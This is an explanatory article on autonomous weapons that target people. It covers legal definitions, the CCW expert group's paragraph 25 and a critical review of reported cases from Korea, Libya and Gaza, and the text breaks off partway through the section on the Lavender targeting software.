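# Autonomous weapons that target people: carrying out orders and choosing targets

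## What is an autonomous weapon, and when does it target people?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by shooting it or exploding against it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades and have used them mostly against incoming missiles, radars and ships. The sharpest disagreement today is over autonomous weapons that would target people.

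International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research arm, although a UN expert group has included a working characterisation in its draft texts since 2024. Most definitions describe what the weapon does rather than how sophisticated it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes this approach in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under its definition, a person, the operator, activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensor-readable features that it treats as marking a target. A weapon that works this way is autonomous whether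 or not it uses artificial intelligence.

A profile for a type of military vehicle might combine its outline, infrared signature and speed. The operator can know the profile and the search area, but generally cannot know which vehicle will match, or exactly when and where. "Select" in this sense implies no deliberation, so even a pressure plate selects the person who steps on it.

The word "autonomy" is ambiguous. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to shape US policy, pointed out in 2014 that people use it for the relationship between operator and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, he compared a mine with a toaster: both run on simple switches with no person involved once they are on, and the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping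 the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, likewise attached autonomy to particular functions. Letting a drone navigate by itself raises few legal or ethical difficulties, but letting it pick its own targets raises many.

### The stages of an attack

US military doctrine divides an attack into six stages, which soldiers call the kill chain. Engineers can automate each of them separately.

| Stage | What it involves | How a machine can do it |
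|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting a possible target | Radar software picks out an object and alerts a person |
| Fix | Establishing where and what it is | A computer works out an aircraft's position and likely identity |
| Track | Following it as it moves | A sensor keeps the object in view |
| Target | Choosing to attack it, and with which weapon | Software matches a signal to a stored profile and starts an attack |
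| Engage | Applying force | A guidance system steers the missile and a fuse times the explosion |
| Assess | Checking the result and the need for another strike | Software compares images from before and after |

A weapon is autonomous if no person intervenes in either the "target" or the "engage" stage after activation, however crude the rest of it is. A weapon can use machines at nearly every stage and still fall outside this definition. A cruise missile, for example, flies itself to its destination, but a person has chosen that destination. Boulanin found a growing consensus among diplomats and experts that concern should centre on battlefield intelligence and the use of force, which some of them call the "critical functions". Movement, self-repair and cooperation between machines matter less to the law.

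A weakness of this approach is that it assumes the important automation is in the weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Software that finds and ranks targets hours before a launch can shape an attack as much as anything inside the missile.

### The US classes

The most detailed public classification is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 text and sorts weapons by who selects the target.

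A *semi-autonomous weapon* is meant, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may find, identify, track and prioritise potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group must be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a general category, such as any tank of a certain model.

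An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive treats *operator-supervised autonomous weapons* as a subclass. These also select their own targets, but they are designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Academic writers often speak instead of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", terms that roughly match semi-autonomous, supervised and unsupervised weapons. Supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Scharre noted that operators may not realise a system is malfunctioning until it has attacked something it should not have. At that point they can only prevent further mistakes.

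Hardware alone doesn't determine a weapon's class either, because a change of procedure could quickly move the same drone into another class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. According to the article, the drones could carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice.

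A weapon's class helps determine whether it needs senior review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships are also exempt, but only if they fire at "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The Department of Defense's 2012 version made the same distinction more explicitly, allowing such defences "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Neither version forbids weapons that select people, but such weapons must go through the senior review.

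These rules may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. As of early December 2026, no reissued text appears to be public.

### Four devices

Before firing a homing missile, a fighter pilot sees a computer's report of an aircraft beyond visual range, weighs its height, speed and identification signals, and decides to attack. Some missiles lock on before launch. Others switch on their seekers only after flying to a set point, so the pilot has to time and place the shot to ensure that only the intended aircraft is in the seeker's view. In either case, the pilot may be unable to recall the missile, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the aircraft or group of aircraft to attack.

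The US Navy's **Phalanx ship-defence gun** uses radar to detect and track incoming threats, and in automatic mode it fires on those that fit its settings. These threats can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Under the US scheme, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, instead classifies it as an out-of-the-loop system, on the ground that a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine.

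An anti-personnel landmine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. No one approves that explosion, so the ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine that a soldier sets off by remote command is not autonomous. The US directive does not cover mines. Scharre defends the usual practice of treating them separately on the grounds that they are simple and predictable, and that whoever laid them knows where they are. But that knowledge does little to protect a farmer who crosses the field years later. A mine's target profile may be only a certain weight on a plate, so a child can set it off as well as a soldier.

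Decision-support software may sift through images or intercepted messages and give an officer a ranked list of people or buildings to attack. The software applies no force, so by itself it is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's definition excludes it. The officer still has to approve the target, but how good a safeguard that is depends on what the officer can check and how much time they have.

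### Aiming at people and aiming at things with people inside

An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one designed or used to apply force directly to people. The clearest case is a weapon whose target profile describes a human being, perhaps by body heat and outline. Other weapons count because of how they are used. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in a given area. Its target profile isn't specific to people, but the gun will shoot them if a commander sets it up on a footpath.

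Other weapons aim at objects and kill the people in them. The US sensor fuzed weapon, which Scharre describes, scatters small munitions over a group of vehicles. When a munition's infrared sensor detects the heat of a vehicle below, the munition fires a charge into the vehicle, killing the crew. A torpedo that homes in on a warship can kill hundreds of sailors, far more than most weapons that aim at individuals. We can therefore infer little about how many people a weapon will kill from whether it targets people or objects.

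Whether a weapon targets people or objects matters legally because a person's legal status can change within seconds, through a wound or a gesture of surrender. A tank or a warship is military by nature and will almost certainly still be so an hour after someone activates the weapon. The ICRC bases much of its case for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons on this difference.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not clear-cut, however, because a weapon aimed at objects can still be very dangerous to people. The ICRC itself warns that a weapon programmed to target utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A tank crew who want to surrender are also as entitled to protection as a soldier on foot, but a weapon that recognises only the shape of a tank cannot detect that they are surrendering.

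### The rules of war in plain words

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its duties fall on people, so commanders and operators must judge whether an attack is lawful and are accountable for that judgement.

**Distinction** means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether they are doing so can depend on their motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them stays protected, while one who steals them for the enemy becomes a lawful target. The two thefts could look identical on camera. When doubt remains, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers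 to presume that the person is a civilian.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker judges both beforehand, from what is reasonably foreseeable. The deaths of enemy combatants do not count as harm in this comparison, so a warship's crew would not be counted, but civilian passengers would.

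The rule of **precautions in attack** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account.

People who are out of the fight (**hors de combat**) because of surrender, wounds, sickness or capture are no longer lawful targets, even if they were shooting a minute earlier. A related rule prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

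States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also **review new weapons** to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a weapon needs a new review if machine learning changes how it selects targets. The US directive separately requires legal reviews before the senior officials approve a system.

Autonomy changes when people have to make these judgements. A rifleman can look at the person in front of him before he fires, but the operator of an autonomous weapon has to judge, when activating it, every strike it might make anywhere in its area of operation for as long as it stays active. The ICRC therefore considers that each attack starts when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that others disagree.

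### Two questions that people often run together

How much a weapon decides and whether its target is a person are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible. Arguments about "killer robots" tend to merge the two questions.

| | The target is an object | The target is a person |
|---|---|---|
| **An operator picks the specific target** | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft | A guided munition that an operator locks on to a particular fighter |
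| **The machine finds the target within a category** | A Phalanx gun firing at incoming missiles | An anti-personnel mine, or a sentry gun covering a footpath |

Proposals to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons concern only the bottom right-hand cell, where a machine selects a person as the target. They are limited in this way because a ban on all machine selection would take away a ship's defence against missiles, and a ban on every weapon aimed at people would outlaw the infantry rifle.

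## When does a weapon carry out an order, and when does it choose the target?

Imagine an armed drone that can fire several times, and an operator who might give it any of four orders. The first is to strike a particular man whom the operator has marked on the video feed. The second is to strike the squad the operator has identified in a certain trench. The third is broader, to strike any armed person in a given square kilometre during the next hour. The fourth and broadest is to stop the enemy crossing the river.

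Before the drone fires, a person or a machine has to decide the aim of the attack, which category of target serves that aim, and which individual person or object to hit. The four orders divide these decisions differently between the person and the machine.

| Order | Who fixes the aim | Who fixes the category | Who fixes the individual | What the operator knows at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the marked man | People | People | The operator | Which man it is, where he is and what is around him |
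| Strike the squad in the trench | People | People | The operator fixes the group, and the drone decides whom to hit first | Roughly how many soldiers there are, where they are and what is nearby |
| Strike any armed person in the square kilometre | People | People | The drone | The area, the hour and the target profile, but not who will match it |
| Stop the river crossing | People | The drone | The drone | The goal, but not what kinds of target the drone will attack |

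The drone may still have to follow the marked man through smoke and time its shot, but none of this changes whom it attacks. Even in this case, the operator can't know whether the man will drop his rifle and raise his hands in the seconds before impact.

When the target is a squad, the drone has slightly more to decide. If the operator has watched eight soldiers enter the trench, the drone may select which one to hit first. The operator has already seen that person and judged him a lawful target, unless someone else has climbed in since.

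In the square kilometre, the operator supplies only a description, and the drone finds the people who fit it. He may have good reason to expect only enemy fighters there, perhaps because the villagers left a week ago, but he doesn't know who will die, or whether anyone will. Being armed also doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. A police officer, a farmer guarding his sheep and a wounded soldier with a rifle slung over his shoulder could all fit the description.

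A drone ordered to stop a river crossing would have to work out what the crossing depends on. It might attack soldiers on the bank, trucks carrying bridge sections, or a ferry that villagers also use. Human officers routinely receive such orders and plan how to carry them out. A narrow system could not do this, because people have to give it a target profile. A machine capable of this would be forming subgoals that no person had set, and some definitions reserve "autonomous" for machines with that sort of understanding.

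### Selection as a narrowing of candidates

Armed forces select a target through a series of steps, although in ordinary speech the phrase suggests a single act. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, follows a target through NATO's planning procedure. The alliance's governing council first approves the broad sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff search for members of those sets and build a file on each candidate. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, and a formal review decides whether the candidate is a lawful military objective. Some candidates then go on a target list, and others go on a restricted list or a no-strike list. The commander ranks the remaining targets and approves some of them. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the person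 or object in front of them is the approved target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, soldiers apply the same kinds of criteria faster and less formally.

Selection is therefore a gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates. Software already helps at many points, but Sari finds no existing system that automates all of it. An autonomous weapon usually takes over at the final stage. It searches an area, compares what it senses with a stored profile, and commits to attacking what matches. People have done the earlier narrowing. For the square-kilometre order, they have decided that enemy fighters are worth attacking, that carrying a weapon marks someone as a fighter, and where and when to look. The drone then narrows the pool from everyone in that area to one man standing by a well.

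As this account shows, the machine doesn't pick its victims from everyone in the world. But the number of steps people perform is a poor measure of their control, because the drone's one step determines who dies.

Sari thinks a deployed weapon can't realistically run the whole sequence for now, which is roughly what the river order would require. It would need nearly as much computing power as an intelligence headquarters, live access to wider intelligence, and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. These are practical limits, and he expects machines to do more of the work as the technology matures.

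At the other extreme, a weapon that attacks a target people have already chosen does not select a target in Sari's sense, however sophisticated its guidance. The marked man is an example of such a target. But a change of settings can make this kind of weapon start selecting. This happens if a pilot widens the search of a missile that locks on after launch, so that it may strike anything of a given type within an area.

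Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether a landmine selects its target. Sari holds that it does not, because it applies no discriminating criteria and merely reacts to whoever steps on it. The ICRC counts that reaction as selection. A drone that searches for armed people is much more technologically advanced than a mine, but the person who deploys either weapon does not know whom it will kill.

### The four parts of checking a target

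Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into four parts, which the example of the marked man illustrates. The attacker must *gather information*, so the operator watches the man carry a rifle and move with an enemy unit. The attacker must also *assess its reliability* by considering how clear the picture is and whether it is out of date. *Legal characterisation* is the judgement that the man is a fighter and is not wounded, surrendering or otherwise protected. Finally, *individuation* means confirming that the man in the drone's sights is the man the operator assessed.

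Individuation matters because the duty concerns the particular person or object that the weapon will strike. Sari points out that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but knowing this doesn't help an attacker tell whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International appeal judges took a similar view in the *Dragomir Milošević* case, which arose from the siege of Sarajevo. They rejected the defence's attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and held that distinguishing civilians from combatants requires a case-by-case assessment. An order to strike anyone armed in a square kilometre conflicts with that ruling unless something reliably checks each person.

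The law does not require certainty, and states disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Under the US manual, being a male of military age is not enough by itself. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon has to turn one of these standards into a threshold that a computer can apply.

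Sari compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons to show how people and machines can share the four parts. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to an area and circles there, listening for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known enemy air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Its operators don't need to know beforehand where any radar is.

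The SPICE-250, made by Rafael, is a guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. In standard use, the operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a wider use, in which operators send such a weapon to search an area for two categories of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery. The weapon would classify what it found, rank the matches and divide its attack among them.

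| Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250 type in Sari's wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library, and the weapon detects signals in the area | People construct the profiles, and the weapon's camera searches the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence, and the weapon tests each match | The same, but the match depends on visual features the system has learned |
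| Legal characterisation | People do this for the whole category before launch | People do this for each category before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon does this as it strikes | The weapon does this and must then track the target until impact |

The weapons in the second column leave more to the machine. An object belongs to the Harpy's target category because it emits a hostile radar signal. The SPICE-250 type relies on visual features that are only a proxy for what makes an object a military objective, so its reliability depends on how closely those features correlate with that status. The weapon then has to keep track of the same object during the delay between finding it and hitting it. Sari also worries that a system that learned by adjusting its own profiles or confidence thresholds would start to blur the line between applying a person's legal judgement and making a new one.

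Neither of these weapons searches for people. The square-kilometre order resembles the wider use of the SPICE-250, but a rifle is weaker evidence of a lawful target than the shape of a self-propelled gun.

### Can the operator finish the check before launch?

If people have preselected the target, they can complete all four parts of the duty before they deploy the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, a short article that makes the same argument as Sari's paper. They can't do this if the weapon finds its own target, because at activation there is no particular person or object to individuate. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at that moment, and that it continues until the actual target is identified.

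Commanders also have a duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which they cannot do without knowing what the weapon will hit and what surrounds it. In the square-kilometre order, an armed man alone in a field and an armed man in a crowded market require quite different assessments. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which is slower. The weapon can make the assessment itself, though he considers current systems too unsophisticated. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, which would make it much less useful.

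The ICRC, by contrast, concludes that people must make legal determinations before activating the weapon, for every strike that might follow, because these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may still do technical tasks. The ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the area and the duration because narrower limits make it more realistic for a person to foresee what the weapon will hit.

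There are good reasons for this position. The rules address people, whom a court can hold responsible. Judging whether someone is a lawful target also depends on context and values, which the ICRC argues a generalised target profile cannot capture. If part of the check happens after launch, when no person is involved, perhaps nobody makes that judgement.

Sari replies that this position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it allows only people to make the legal determinations, and one of those determinations depends on a target that does not yet exist at activation. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, among other scholars, accept that result, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, since a machine that compares a signal with a profile, to a set level of confidence, is already doing part of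 what the law means by verification. He finds nothing in the wording of the duty that reserves each step to a human being. For instance, the rule on doubt requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian, and a weapon can comply by holding its fire below a certain confidence level.

A defender of the ICRC could answer that the law requires only what is feasible. An operator arguably meets that requirement, even without seeing the target, by confining the weapon so tightly that anything it could match would be a lawful target. This works fairly well for a Harpy searching for enemy radars but badly for weapons that target people, because limiting the area cannot exclude soldiers who are wounded or have just surrendered.

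Sari's argument shows that a step remains undone at launch, but not that a machine can perform that step when the target is a human being. He says this depends on the system's capabilities and the circumstances. He adds that, all else being equal, the law requires a person's involvement if that person could feasibly check the target with greater confidence than the machine. Unlike the ICRC, he would still allow a machine to perform all four parts in some cases, if it was good enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

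### Paragraph 25

The Group of Governmental Experts, in which 128 states discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, has spent years trying to define this boundary. Its drafts list what a weapon must do without human intervention to count as autonomous, and the wording has changed repeatedly. In 2019 the Group referred to "identification, selection or engagement of a target", so autonomy in any one of the three might count. A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair shortened this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying.

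Some states objected that identification is a separate phase. They feared that the shorter wording would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from others that the Group had not meant to cover. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) restored identification and required all three functions. It also added that a weapon could still qualify if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, a government could have argued that its drone was not autonomous because a person had entered "armed people" as its target description.

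Part of the difficulty was that delegates used "identify" in at least five senses, by Sari's count: detecting that something is there, recognising the particular target an operator intended, matching an object to a profile, drawing up that profile before launch, and judging that something is legally a military objective. In the square-kilometre order, the drone detects objects and matches them to a profile that people have drawn up. Sari and the ICRC disagree about who makes the legal judgement.

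If the definition requires all three functions and "select" means final approval, an officer who approves whatever a machine proposes could take the whole system outside the definition. Sari accepts that this is a real problem. He would solve it by returning to "select and engage", reading "select" broadly, and looking at how people and the machine actually divide the work.

The draft of 5 June 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon joined to "functionally integrated technological components". Together these "can identify, select, and engage a target", and do so "without intervention by a human operating the system". Under subparagraph A, a system still qualifies if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" have determined "the specific target or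 group of targets" that it will engage.

This became paragraph 25 of the draft final report. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called it a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to reduce its scope. At the last session, which opened on 31 August, delegates disagreed over the second sentence. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested "specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automated transcript of that afternoon's debate, shows Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh supporting "group of specific targets" instead, as the ICRC had proposed. Bangladesh argued that the chair's wording could let a system find individuals within a broader category, while the alternative made clear that a person had determined each target. Spain thought that "specific" already applied to the group, and South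 Korea agreed with the chair that putting "specific" before "targets" would be redundant.

On 4 September, hours before the Group adopted its report, the chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and put his understanding of paragraph 25 on the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. He distinguished this from a category or class within which the system itself determines what to engage, and said that a weapon that works this way remains within the characterisation.

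He also explained the words "is capable of", which had by then replaced the June draft's "can". He said the test is what a system is able to do, not its design purpose or primary function. The Group had considered proposals to make those decisive but had not adopted them. The US directive differs because it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. Under the chair's reading, a company could not keep a drone that was able to find its own targets out of paragraph 25 by selling it for attacks on targets that operators mark.

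The Group adopted the final report by consensus that evening. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the characterisation as part of a set of elements for a possible future instrument. The characterisation is not binding by itself, and Türkiye accepted it as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. It matters in practice because it determines which weapons the other elements cover, though none of them bans targeting people as such.

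The chair's understanding applies fairly clearly to the four orders. The marked man is a specific target, and the squad in the trench is a specific group, much like his example of a formation, so both orders fall under the exclusion. "Any armed person" is a category, so the square-kilometre order falls within the characterisation. The river order does too, since it leaves even more to the drone.

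The same drone could receive all four orders, however. Its capabilities bring it within paragraph 25, while the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack. The chair told delegates to read the two sentences together, but his statement does not settle whether an order to strike the marked man takes the drone itself outside the characterisation or only that use of it. New Zealand wanted the exclusion read narrowly, so that it would not exempt such systems or uses from safeguards that otherwise apply.

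### A large group, a long wait and a lost target

Suppose the operator identifies an enemy battalion instead of a squad, with several hundred soldiers spread through a forest and two villages. The battalion is a particular formation, and the chair's statement sets no maximum size for a group. But the operator has not seen most of its members, so the drone has to identify them. If it does so by detecting uniforms and rifles, its task is almost the same as in the square-kilometre order.

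The more convincing reading is that naming a formation is not enough for the exclusion to apply. The exclusion makes sense when people have already settled who or what is in the group and the machine only engages its members. If membership depends on what the machine finds, the group functions as a category, whatever it is called in the order. The problem is worse with people than with tanks, because soldiers scatter, mix with civilians and change their clothes, while a tank column stays recognisable.

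A person's choice of target can become outdated even if the order stays the same. Suppose the drone circles for six hours before attacking the trench. By then the squad may have left, and medics or a family sheltering from shellfire may have taken its place. Ireland argued in the debate on 31 August that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand supported this. The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September includes no time limit.

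Existing law fills some of this gap. Sari describes verification as a duty that continues until the attack, and British, Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing their targets. An operator who sends a drone against the trench on six-hour-old information may therefore break the law even if the drone counts as semi-autonomous. The claim that people can complete all four parts before launch holds best when the flight is short, or when they can keep watching and call off the attack.

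Suppose the marked man walks into a house and the drone loses sight of him. Ten minutes later, three men come out. Norway's manual requires attackers to re-identify a person they have lost from sight, but it does not settle what happens when a machine does the re-identifying. If the drone can reliably tell which of the three is the marked man, it is still carrying out the operator's choice or, in the terms of a 2025 background paper by the chair, recognising the intended target. If it has only the description "tall man in a dark jacket" and two of them fit, the drone is choosing which one to attack, even though the operator's order names one man.

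The simplest safeguard is to make the drone return the decision to the operator whenever it loses its target, but jamming may have cut the link. Another option is to let the drone attack something else. Rafael lets users of the SPICE-250 set the policy on whether a bomb that can't find its assigned target may strike another, and the company has said that it might add automatic selection of a secondary target. A drone with such a setting could be sent to kill one man and, after losing him, kill another whom no person had chosen.

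## Which systems have selected people, and how much did the machine decide?

Landmines have killed people for generations without anyone approving each target, but hardly any weapons that sense and classify their targets are well documented as having done so. Loitering weapons are drones that circle over an area and dive on the targets they find. In the late 2010s, Boulanin counted only four in service that could find, track and attack a target on their own. All four were Israeli, and armies seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

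The best-known reports of machines selecting people come from the Korean border, Libya, Gaza and Ukraine. The cases differ in who or what set the category of target, who or what picked the individual, and whether a person could stop the attack. The quality of the evidence also varies greatly.

### A sentry gun on the Korean border

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Work on it began in 2006, and the first reported tests in the zone took place in 2010. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software that can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. The gun can call out a warning and recognise when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands. If the intruder doesn't surrender, it can fire a light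 machine gun at a range of up to 800 metres.

People set the category of target very broadly. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy, because the fortifications keep civilians out and people fleeing the North usually go through China, Laos and Thailand instead. The engineers relied on the fences to separate civilians from combatants, so the software only has to tell people from animals. A refugee who did take the direct route would match the profile as well as a commando would, and his life would depend on the gun or its operator noticing his raised hands.

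Accounts conflict on whether the gun or a human selects the person to shoot. Velez-Green considers reliable the reports that the gun can select and fire at a person by itself, while a nearby operator can switch it off. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a California university's report for the US Navy's research office. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it.

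Samsung denied this. In 2007 the company said that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". A sales brochure, Samsung Techwin's *SGR series*, is consistent with the denial. It describes a model called the SGR-1, whose tracking cameras can select and follow priority targets automatically. The gun is an optional extra that an operator fires remotely while a strike team is on its way. Boulanin also reports that the SGR-A1 can only alert an operator, who then takes control, speaks to the intruder and decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

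The more direct evidence supports the maker's account. Yoo's "should" could just as easily express a design principle as hint at a hidden mode. Velez-Green concluded that nobody could be sure, and added that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode after the bad press the gun had received. That gives them a motive to conceal one, but it doesn't show that one exists. However, a brochure can't rule out a special version for the army.

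An automatic mode would also have limited value against a lone intruder. Someone detected two miles away needs about half an hour to walk within range, which leaves an operator plenty of time. Velez-Green's case for automatic fire is based on other situations, such as waves of attackers overwhelming the operators or a sniper escaping while an operator gets permission to fire.

There is no such dispute about the Super aEgis II, a heavier sentry gun from another South Korean company, DODAAM. Boulanin reports that its designers meant it to detect, question, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then order each shot. The gun also kept a supervised mode and a fully autonomous one. According to DODAAM, all the gun's users at the time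 had chosen to have an operator order the shots. The gun could still fire without an operator's order if a customer later changed the setting.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that explodes close to its target. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu describes it as an anti-personnel drone that can use machine learning to select human targets, though a pilot can also fly it by hand. It became famous in 2021, when news outlets reported that it might have been the first drone to hunt down people by itself.

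That story rests on two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. The paragraphs concern the spring of 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces with Turkish help. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

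This passage establishes much less than the headlines suggested. The "or" leaves unclear whether the autonomous weapons or the combat drones, which had pilots, hit any given target. "Without requiring data connectivity" describes what the weapons could do, and the experts never state that an operator's link was off during a particular attack. Convoys are mostly vehicles, so the drones may have been looking for trucks rather than people. The experts give no date, place or death toll for any Kargu-2 strike. The passage's only mention of "significant casualties" refers, grammatically at least, to Haftar's air-defence systems, and the experts attribute those losses to the piloted and autonomous weapons together.

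The sourcing is also thin. The experts cite a confidential source for a nearby sentence about jamming, but give no footnote for the sentence about how the autonomous weapons were programmed. Their findings on the supply of the drones, which was their main task, are better supported. They list the transfer of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the embargo and date its identification to 27 May 2020.

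Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the experts implied some probably had. Nasu agreed that the experts had not said for certain that any had died. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, went further, writing that the panel could provide no evidence that the drones had operated autonomously. STM said that the Kargu identifies and tracks targets with computer vision but needs a human operator to engage them. An engineer who had worked on the drone told Borsari the same privately in 2023.

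STM has an interest in denying that its product killed people unsupervised, but also in making the product sound advanced. In 2025 it called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but in the same announcement described it diving on a drone pilot's position "under operator control". The company's use of the word "autonomous" is therefore poor evidence of whether a person was in control.

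If the experts were right, people set the category of target when they programmed the drone, the drone picked the individual target, and nobody could stop it once it was out of contact. This would be especially worrying in a retreat with many wounded, because Nasu doubts that image processing can reliably detect someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. STM's account would mean that an operator chose every target. No published evidence shows which account is correct.

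### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It is a decision-support system rather than a weapon, because it did not fire anything. This section includes it because, if the reports are accurate, it had more influence over who was killed than most weapons do.

The main account is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, the army designed the software to mark all suspected operatives in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the officers said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. A copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database also quotes a commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli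 signals-intelligence unit, who had argued for building such a machine because he believed it would relieve a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

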